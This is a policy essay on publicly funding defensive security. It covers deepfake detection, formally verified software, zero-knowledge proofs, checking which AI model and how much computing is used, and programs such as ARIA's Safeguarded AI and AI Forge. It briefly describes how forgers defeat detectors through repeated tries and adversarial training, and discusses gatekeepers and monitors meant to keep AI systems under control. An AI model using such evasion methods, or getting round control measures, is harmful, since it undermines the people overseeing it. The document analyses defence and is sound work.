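Detectors have no secret key, so a forger can practice against a copy of one, as a criminal can with a malware detector. The simplest method is to make many versions of a fake and post one that passes. If a detector catches 95% of a forger's videos and each version has an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. In practice, the versions resemble each other, which lowers the chance, but a forger also learns from each failure.

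A more skilled forger can train a generator against the detector. Generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, are built this way. One network produces images, a second is trained to detect them, and the first improves until its images go undetected. Researchers have also defeated good detectors by changing a picture in ways too small for people to notice.

The organizers of recent tests have tried to guard against this risk. Chandra and colleagues share their collection only with people who can show that they work on detection or at a research institution. Trapeznikov and colleagues kept their test videos secret, and Liu and colleagues keep the correct answers on their own server. DARPA made SemaFor's catalog open, so any researcher can build on the tools, but forgers can also test their fakes against them. A company that offers detection as an online service can at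 least limit how many files a customer checks and watch for somebody submitting 50 versions of the same video.

Open detectors have probably given forgers little help so far, because forgers have little need of it. Ordinary reposting removes many traces of forgery, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which lowering a file's quality defeated most open-source detectors. In the measure D − A, the attackers' gain, A, is therefore close to zero, but so is D if hardly anyone uses the tools. Better detectors could raise both. If platforms came to rely on a detector that still worked after reposting, forgers would have good reason to practice evading it, and they could do so for free if it were open.

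## Verification: proving what software and AI systems do

Verification can prove that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. If the proof is correct, attackers can't find such a flaw through practice, whereas a forger can practice against a deepfake detector until a fake gets through. The case that verification is an unusually good use of public money rests on two claims, which were largely true when DARPA tried the idea on a helicopter in the 2010s but which AI has since weakened. The first is that a proof, such as one showing that a pump controller ignores forged commands, gives attackers very little. The second is that government funding is unlikely to replace private money, because few customers pay for such proofs.

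### A helicopter that hackers could not take over

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a proof covers all of them. A program called a proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

People still have to trust the specification. Suppose it requires only that a sorting program return a list in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list can't be out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

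From 2012 to 2017, DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) applied formal verification to vehicles, including a hobby quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by the program's managers, the program first hired professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The hackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They took over the quadcopter in flight, and they could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

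Researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, and proved three things about the result:

- The software never reads or writes memory it should not touch, which rules out many common break-ins.
- It discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authorized sender.
- It eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it. Without this requirement, a drone that ignored everybody would count as secure.

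The hackers got another six weeks with full access to the code and failed to break in.

Few owners can afford to rewrite most of a vehicle's software, so the next test left some of the old code in place. The researchers divided the mission computer into sealed compartments using seL4, a small operating system core whose designers had already proved it correct. One compartment held ordinary, unproved camera software. The hackers received complete control of that compartment and wrecked the software, but they could not reach the other compartments or disturb the flight.

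In February 2017 the team tried this on the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot aboard. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by engineers on the project, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

The engineers claim less than DARPA, whose account suggests that an entire program can have the certainty of a theorem. Much of the software on the vehicles had no formal proof, and the argument connecting the proofs about seL4 to the security of the whole aircraft was still informal. The rules of the test excluded radio jamming and physical tampering.

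The attackers' gain, A, is also not exactly zero. The quadcopter's code is public, so a hostile army could use it to build a drone that defenders cannot hack. Defenders could still jam it or shoot it down, so the gain is probably small.

### Eleven years of proof for 10,000 lines

Fisher and colleagues collected the costs of several verified programs, including these:

| Program | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
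|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | Messages about 10% slower than in a comparable unverified system |
| CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code | 42,000 in total | 3 | Its output runs 12% slower than a standard tool's |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 in total | 0.5 | 24% slower |

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, and the proof took 11. The team spent nine more on its tools. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives a figure of about 20 person-years, which matches the total for the proof and tools.

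Verifying all 4.9 million lines of Wireshark, one of the programs in the AI Cyber Challenge, would take about 5,400 person-years at a rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods, so all of them together would have needed more than a year.

HACMS avoided much of this cost by verifying only the components that isolated the others. Once seL4 was verified, Boeing's own engineers could do most of the work on the helicopter. The engineers' article says this approach can cost less than traditional testing, which is plausible where isolating components is enough to secure the system. The approach doesn't help when a program's security depends on one large, complicated component.

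The use of formal proofs was also limited because they delay a product's release and because the law has seldom made software companies pay for the damage their flaws cause. Fisher and colleagues expected full proofs to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulators, courts or insurers demanded them. Companies did pay for cheaper forms of verification that were quick and did not require doctoral-level expertise. Facebook's Infer, for example, checked a programmer's changes in under ten minutes, but it ruled out only a couple of kinds of error.

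The Pentagon has been slow to adopt the method too. DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) counts more than 20 transitions of DARPA's formal methods work into military purchasing programs. But a Senate committee still had to direct the department, in its report on the 2026 defense bill, to write a strategy for using this research. Shull's slides, from May 2026, list a shortage of experts and a lack of policies that reward adoption as obstacles. They propose five successive levels, starting with an automatically produced map of a system's parts, so that contractors don't have to begin with full proofs. DARPA's later PROVERS program similarly aims to let ordinary developers produce and maintain verified software, according to *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*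 (Cofer, 2024).

Public research institutes in Australia and France had developed seL4 and CompCert before HACMS began, and Fisher and colleagues call the existence of both crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program. DARPA paid for combining such tools in real vehicles and for a very convincing test. Private investors would have been very unlikely to fund that test, in which hired hackers attacked a helicopter with a pilot inside.

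### When AI writes the proof

Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is mechanical. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal task for language models. An invalid proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or 375 times the length of seL4's. According to the Russian software news site OpenNET (2026), Claude turned the libraries' existing automated tests into specifications, then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error.

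That is a much weaker property than seL4's full correctness, since a library could pass and still give wrong answers. The proofs also cover machine code for RISC-V processors, which few personal computers or phones use. Proofs for the more common x86 processors are at an earlier stage. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the complete run of an ordinary x86 Linux program. AI models worked on the proof with expert guidance.

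While writing its proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed. This complicates the claim that verification gives attackers little. A failed proof of existing code can point to a flaw, and attackers can run the same tools on the same public code. A finished proof helps defenders more than another flaw report does, because it rules out a whole class of flaws in that version. But until the maintainers fix the code and users install the new version, proving existing software correct is dual use, like the flaw-finding contests.

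As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of advice, but the empty list shows that they are right. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, a widely used proof checker, has had a soundness bug, and recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

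### Proving a secret without telling it

Anyone can read a seL4 proof, but sometimes the person making a claim needs to keep the evidence secret. A zero-knowledge proof lets them convince others that the claim is true without revealing that evidence.

Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben is color-blind and suspects that they are the same color. He holds both balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and the chance of guessing right k times in a row is

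(1/2)ᵏ

If she were guessing, the chance of 20 correct answers would be less than one in a million. Ben now knows that the colors differ, but he still can't tell which ball is red.

A computer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about a program is true without revealing the secret information behind it. DARPA's SIEVE program, announced in 2019, funded zero-knowledge proofs for large, complicated statements. Blockchain companies had already paid for a good deal of research on these proofs, but they mostly wanted short proofs about payments, so DARPA had a reasonable case that its money would support additional research.

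In 2021 DARPA reported that Galois, a company that had also worked on HACMS, could prove that it knew of a flaw in image software for the Game Boy Advance, an old handheld game console, without revealing how to exploit the flaw. Convincing the other party took about eight minutes. The flaw was already public, so the proof was only a demonstration.

Zero-knowledge proofs could be useful now. Anthropic publishes cryptographic fingerprints for the flaws it finds, and zero-knowledge proofs could show that those flaws are real, which the fingerprints do not. Criminals could use the technique too. A hacker selling a way into Windows, for example, could prove to the buyer that it works without giving it away. The defenders' gain, D, may still be larger than the attackers' gain, A.

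### Which model, and how much computing?

A treaty limiting AI training would depend on checking how much computing power each state has used. A hospital that pays for one model needs to know that the supplier has not substituted a cheaper one. Researchers have proposed several ways to check such claims.

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and inspectors compare it with the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. If a company secretly uses 10% of its chips for a forbidden model, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of those chips with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The method works only if inspectors know where all the chips are, because they can't sample chips in a secret data center.

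A processor can sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, a method called remote attestation. Nvidia builds this into its AI chips for data centers, and iPhones use a similar check before sending private data to Apple's AI servers. Private investment has advanced this method further than other verification methods because privacy helps sell phones. Remote attestation is less reliable when the machine's owner wants to cheat. In October 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from servers with Intel processors using equipment that cost under $1,000, which a state trying to evade a treaty could afford.

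Anyone with a copy of a model can check whether an online service is running the same model by asking both the same questions and comparing the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had released. The test is cheap, but it requires a trusted copy of the model, which the public does not have for closed models like Claude.

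A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That might be fast enough for an occasional audit, but not for every question a hospital asks.

The verification methods that would matter most to a treaty have the strongest case for public money in the field, because they have the fewest customers. No company profits from proving to a rival state how it uses its chips. Yet much of the early support for treaty-oriented hardware came from philanthropists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, held a grant round in 2024 for devices that would attach to AI chips and enforce agreed limits. Governments have so far put more money into proving that software is correct.

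### Safeguarded AI changes course twice

The largest public program of that kind is Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It has a budget of £59 million, and work began in mid-2024. The original plan was to put a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and the world. People would write a mathematical model of a system such as a power grid, along with the limits it must respect. The AI would have to prove that its plan stayed within those limits before it could act.

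In November 2025 ARIA canceled an £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget, that would have paid a nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this system. Program director David Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the necessary abilities would probably "come online soon by default". Few agencies judge the additionality of their spending so openly or act on that judgment so fast. ARIA redirected the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs.

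ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's program page, *Safeguarded AI*, says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep dangerous dual-use AI from general release. In the revised plan, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, also cites the reduced likelihood of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*). A hospital can install verified software whatever AI companies decide, but a gatekeeper offers no protection from a developer that declines to use it.

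ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, followed in May 2026. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and they spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. This resembles HACMS because Kathleen Fisher, who started that program, now runs ARIA.

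ARIA has since chosen eight projects and given them £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA judges teams partly on whether somebody will use the result, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge did not score teams on whether their systems could run outside the competition. The work is due to end in November 2027, so it is too early to know whether anyone will use the results.

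Private companies are now writing proofs for popular open-source code, so ARIA would add little by paying for more of them. It could add more by funding components that connect to old equipment. Dalrymple's favorite was a verified firewall for the links between power stations, water systems and radars, which once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The call also invites teams to verify the proof checkers themselves, on which every other proof depends.

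### AI Forge

The American counterpart, AI Forge, is much newer. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced it in 2026, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NSF describes 15 research challenges in three areas: understanding why AI systems behave as they do, keeping them under control, and making them resistant to attack.

The program's guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), argues that companies neglect these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". AI companies do study all three, so the argument is more convincing for the specialized military versions than for the fields as a whole. One challenge, which is close to the problem of model identity, is to create a verifiable record of an AI system's history, from training to deployment, so that a user can find out "What exactly is running?" Signed files and repeatable training would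 provide some of the evidence. But the customer is an agency checking its own systems, which is easier than checking a rival's.

AI Forge also has a broader purpose than protection. Its guide begins with AI in "warfighting functions", and better control would make AI weapons more dependable, as well as other AI systems. Under the rule used for In-Q-Tel's portfolio, a monitor that stops a hospital's AI agent from deleting records is protective, but a method that keeps a drone swarm on its mission is not.

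AI Forge awards are modest, with a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge* on the application site. Awards last 12 months, and teams should release their results under permissive open-source licenses. In August 2026, the site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

None of these programs has involved the state taking shares in a company. HACMS and SIEVE paid for research by contract, ARIA funds its builders under research agreements, and AI Forge's universities receive subcontracts. Funding the work without taking shares makes sense because open proofs and free checking tools give a shareholder little to own. A state fund could buy shares in companies that sell verification as a service, but it would have to find ones that private investors had overlooked. That is becoming harder as AI makes proofs cheap enough to sell.

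## Funding terms that could favor the defender

A government that pays for a security tool can attach terms to the money. It can refuse to fund weapons, limit whom the company sells to, decide who gets the tool first, or withhold payment until somebody uses it. In-Q-Tel's deals include few such terms, since it receives a small stake and a board observer who cannot vote. A fund could demand more, depending partly on how badly companies need its money.

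### What companies wanted from In-Q-Tel

*Maximizing the Returns of Government Venture Capital Programs* (Mara, 2011), a study for the Pentagon's National Defense University, surveyed about 100 companies backed by In-Q-Tel or by OnPoint, the US Army's venture fund, and 45 replied. Of the In-Q-Tel companies that replied, 59% thought they would very likely have raised enough money without the fund. This is the nearest thing to an estimate of In-Q-Tel's additionality. It rests on the companies' own guesses, but most of them liked the fund and had no obvious reason to play down its importance.

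About a third of the companies said In-Q-Tel's purchase of their shares was highly important for developing their technology, while 65% said this of its payments to adapt a product for government use. Mara advised In-Q-Tel to shift spending from share purchases to adaptation payments.

Getting products into use was the hardest part. About a quarter of the two funds' companies later won government contracts. Employees without security clearances could not talk to the people who might use their product, and many companies did not know how to start selling to the government. Mara heard of similar trouble from corporate venture funds, whose research managers distrusted outside products and saw only extra risk in adopting one.

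Mara's main remedy was a "technology champion", a project manager inside the agency with a personal interest in making the product work. One corporate fund had created champions by letting managers request a type of technology and help choose the company. The Pentagon's 2026 agreement with In-Q-Tel uses a similar idea, which it calls "transition sponsors". But the champion for a tool that protects hospitals would have to work at a hospital, and the Pentagon cannot appoint one there.

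### A mandate that rules out weapons

The simplest term is a list of activities a fund may not invest in. The European Investment Bank (EIB), which is owned by the European Union's member states, has a list that excludes 13 kinds of activity, including weapons and ammunition, tobacco, and casinos (EIB, 2026).

Despite its ban on financing weapons, the European Investment Bank can still finance a weapons maker's other work. Suppose a company plans to spend €10 million of its own on a rescue drone and has no money left for a missile. If the bank pays for the drone, the company can spend its €10 million on the missile.

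The bank has also relaxed its rules repeatedly during the war in Ukraine. Science|Business' *EIB can now fund dual military and civilian-use projects* reported that it dropped a requirement for dual-use projects to earn at least half their revenue from civilian uses. In March 2025 the EIB said it would keep its exclusions "as limited as possible in scope". Since then it has been able to finance purely military projects, though not lethal equipment, according to Agence Europe's *We must always try to do more*.

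The rules for venture funds are looser still. The European Investment Fund (EIF), the European Investment Bank's investment arm, lets a defense fund put up to a third of its invested capital into companies that may make weapons, according to its *Implementation of the EIB Group excluded activities list for intermediated equity investments* (2026). The European Innovation Council, which had funded only civilian work, opened a €100 million defense scheme in June 2026, according to Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence*.

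A nearby war gave European governments a good reason for these changes, but the changes also show that a government may drop an exclusion once it feels threatened. It is also unclear from the EIB's list whether software for breaking into networks, such as Twenty's, counts as a weapon.

BARDA Ventures has a mandate to invest in technology for health emergencies. Specifying the technology is a better design because it excludes companies with nothing protective to offer. The mandate still did not prevent the government from ordering the fund to stop investing in mRNA.

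### Limits on sale and use

A fund could also write conditions into each deal, such as requiring the company to screen its customers or giving the fund a veto over any sale of the technology to a new owner. The fund could hold this veto through a golden share, a single special share that overrides all the others on a few named matters. The British government has one in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for Britain's submarines, to prevent foreign control of the company.

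Funding terms usually restrict who owns a company rather than what it sells. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (2025) opened the Innovation Council to defense. It bars most companies under non-European control from the Council's funding for critical defense technologies, unless the country where they are based approves guarantees. A European-owned company that sells attack tools would satisfy this rule.

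Limits on how a product is used are harder to enforce. A fund with 2% of the shares may never hear about a sale that breaks them, and a government that wants attack tools for itself has little reason to object to such a sale. Companies with other investors can refuse the terms. Those that accept tend to need the money most, so the investment is more likely to support work that would otherwise go unfunded, but some need it because their products are poor. Grants and purchase contracts are better suited to limits on use because the funder can stop paying a company that breaks them.

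### Open release or a head start

Whoever funds a tool may be able to decide who gets it first. DARPA required the AI Cyber Challenge's finalists to publish their systems, while Anthropic's Glasswing gave a new model only to selected defenders, an approach called differential access. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that developers base access on risk, promoting low-risk tools widely, controlling who gets riskier ones, and withholding the most dangerous from nearly everyone except some defenders. By that standard, a public funder should publish software that checks patches but hold back a powerful new tool for finding flaws for a while.

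The head start helps defenders only if they use it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about eight months. American hospitals take 491 days on average, or about 16 months, to install critical security updates on their equipment, according to *Operation Patchlight* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. On those figures, a hospital that received a fix on the first day of the head start would typically install it about eight months after attackers had caught up.

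*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, identifies other gaps in the AI companies' programs. Federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem less involved than technology firms, and Claude Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A restricted model is also an attractive target for thieves. The paper proposes that the US government negotiate its own access agreements and use the models to repair software it owns. It is unusually clear that these repairs would not happen otherwise, because nobody else is in a position to fix that code.

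Restricted access also gives power to whoever grants it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restricting access can widen the gap between rich organizations and the rest.

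A government could instead choose who gets early access by need. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an order setting up a voluntary program to give federal agencies and infrastructure defenders new models up to 90 days early. The White House withdrew it hours before the signing, reportedly over objections that it could harm America's lead in AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Defenders Need an AI Fast-Lane* (2026). Ninety days is less than a fifth of the time hospitals take to install an update.

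### Paying for fixes that people install

A funder could address that delay by paying only once a fix is running in an organization that needs it. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that security companies have little incentive to build products for hospitals, utilities and ports because that market is small and fragmented. They suggest paying for engineers to work inside these organizations, as Palantir's do with its customers.

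Existing programs pay for development rather than adoption. DARPA's follow-on prize rewarded work on flaws in real software, whether or not users installed the repaired versions. The health agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a program to develop patching software for hospitals and test it on a simulated hospital.

*Operation Patchlight* proposed spending $2.4 billion over three years, with $1.4 billion for finding and fixing flaws in open-source code and $1 billion for AI tools that help infrastructure staff with jobs such as installing the fixes. Companies have since invested heavily in repairing open-source code. Besides IBM and Red Hat's $5 billion, Chainguard has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Chainguard joins push to protect open-source software from AI-powered vulnerability hunting* (2026). Public money would therefore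 probably add more by helping hospitals and utilities install the repairs.

Payment per installed fix would be easy to abuse. Contractors would start with the easiest machines, and hospitals would claim for updates they were going to install anyway. Paying only for improvement would reduce those claims. If a hospital group installed 40% of urgent fixes within 30 days last year and 70% this year, the funder would pay for the additional 30 percentage points.

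Rushing updates can also do damage. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that hospitals cannot install every patch without disrupting their work, and often don't need to. The payments should therefore also cover alternatives to patching, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet, and an independent inspector should check a sample of the results.

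Tools for verifying how others use AI chips are a different case because there are hardly any finished products to install. IFP estimated in August 2026 that only about 50 people worldwide work on them. A prize for a demonstration still makes sense here, and IFP proposes a contest in which each team gets a small cluster of AI chips and enters into mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This is a much tougher test than a fixed set of planted flaws, though the organizers would have to be careful about publishing the winning ways to cheat.

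### Promising to buy

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if it meets a published standard. The best-known example is a commitment to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), written by economists who helped design that commitment, describes how it worked.

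Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, launched the scheme in 2009. Developing countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply X million of them annually for ten years earned

X/200 × $1.5 billion

as a bonus on its early doses, and could charge no more than $3.50 a dose apart from the bonus. GSK and Pfizer each started with 30 million doses, which entitled them to $225 million apiece.

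By 2018 the vaccine was reaching nearly half the children in the eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues estimate that it had saved 700,000 lives. *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives almost the same number, 697,000, but for the whole period from 2000 to 2030, so the earlier estimate was probably too high. Both figures count lives saved by the vaccine, and only some of those were saved because of the commitment.

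How much the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines achieved is disputed. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from Doctors Without Borders, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money, and shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. Gavi's second evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines, and concluded that it did little for price competition. The evaluation also concluded that the commitment had increased supply and led to earlier use, but allowed that demand might have been high anyway.

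Kremer and colleagues concede that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a promise. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it at the rotavirus vaccine's pace. A comparison with one other vaccine is not conclusive, but together with Gavi's evaluation it suggests that the money did more for supply and use than for invention. Defensive software also needs help with supply and use.

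Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to promise to buy security tools that meet a performance threshold. IFP wants BARDA to make the same kind of promise for broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that work against many viruses. The antivirals fit the vaccine precedent better, because a security tool could pass its test in 2027 and fail against the attacks of 2029. A contract for security tools would therefore have to require regular retesting.

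Kremer and colleagues also warn that with a simple bonus per dose, a lone supplier can collect the entire fund while producing little. The vaccine scheme avoided this by tying each company's share to the supply it promised. A security version could tie the money to the number of clinics a company serves. After BARDA's mRNA cancellations, companies may also want the money set aside in a separate account before they trust a promise of payment.

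### Thirty million dollars, spent three ways

In an example with invented numbers, a government has $30 million to protect 1,000 hospitals. The score is again D − A, the months defenders gain minus the months attackers gain, with D averaged over all the hospitals. Let u be the share of hospitals that install new protection promptly without help.

- **Equity:** A fund buys shares in a company, which finishes its security tool six months sooner. Only the prompt hospitals benefit, so D = 6u. A few attackers manage to buy the tool, so A = 1.
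- **Contest:** A prize brings forward an open-source tool by ten months, so D = 10u. Attackers can download it too, so A = 3.
- **Paid installation:** The government pays $60,000 each for 500 hospitals, picked at random, to install protection that is already on sale. The slow ones among them get it eight months sooner, so D = 8 × 0.5 × (1 − u), or 4(1 − u). Attackers gain nothing new, so A = 0.

| Net effect in months | u = 20% | u = 50% | u = 80% |
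|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 0.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Contest | −1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Paid installation | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

The ranking depends on the assumption about u. If few hospitals install protection on their own, paying for installation is best and the contest does harm. If most do, the order reverses, because much of the installation money goes to hospitals that did not need it. The three-way tie at 50% results from the particular numbers used here, but the reversal does not depend on them. Large technology companies probably resemble the right-hand column. The 491-day average suggests that hospitals are closer to the left.

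Even if release terms granting differential access cut the attackers' gain from three months to zero, the contest in the left-hand column would score 2.0, still well below paid installation.

The score leaves out one advantage of equity, which is that the investment can return money. According to Mara, OnPoint started with about $62 million and had almost $150 million in assets by 2009. A government could spend gains like that on installation.
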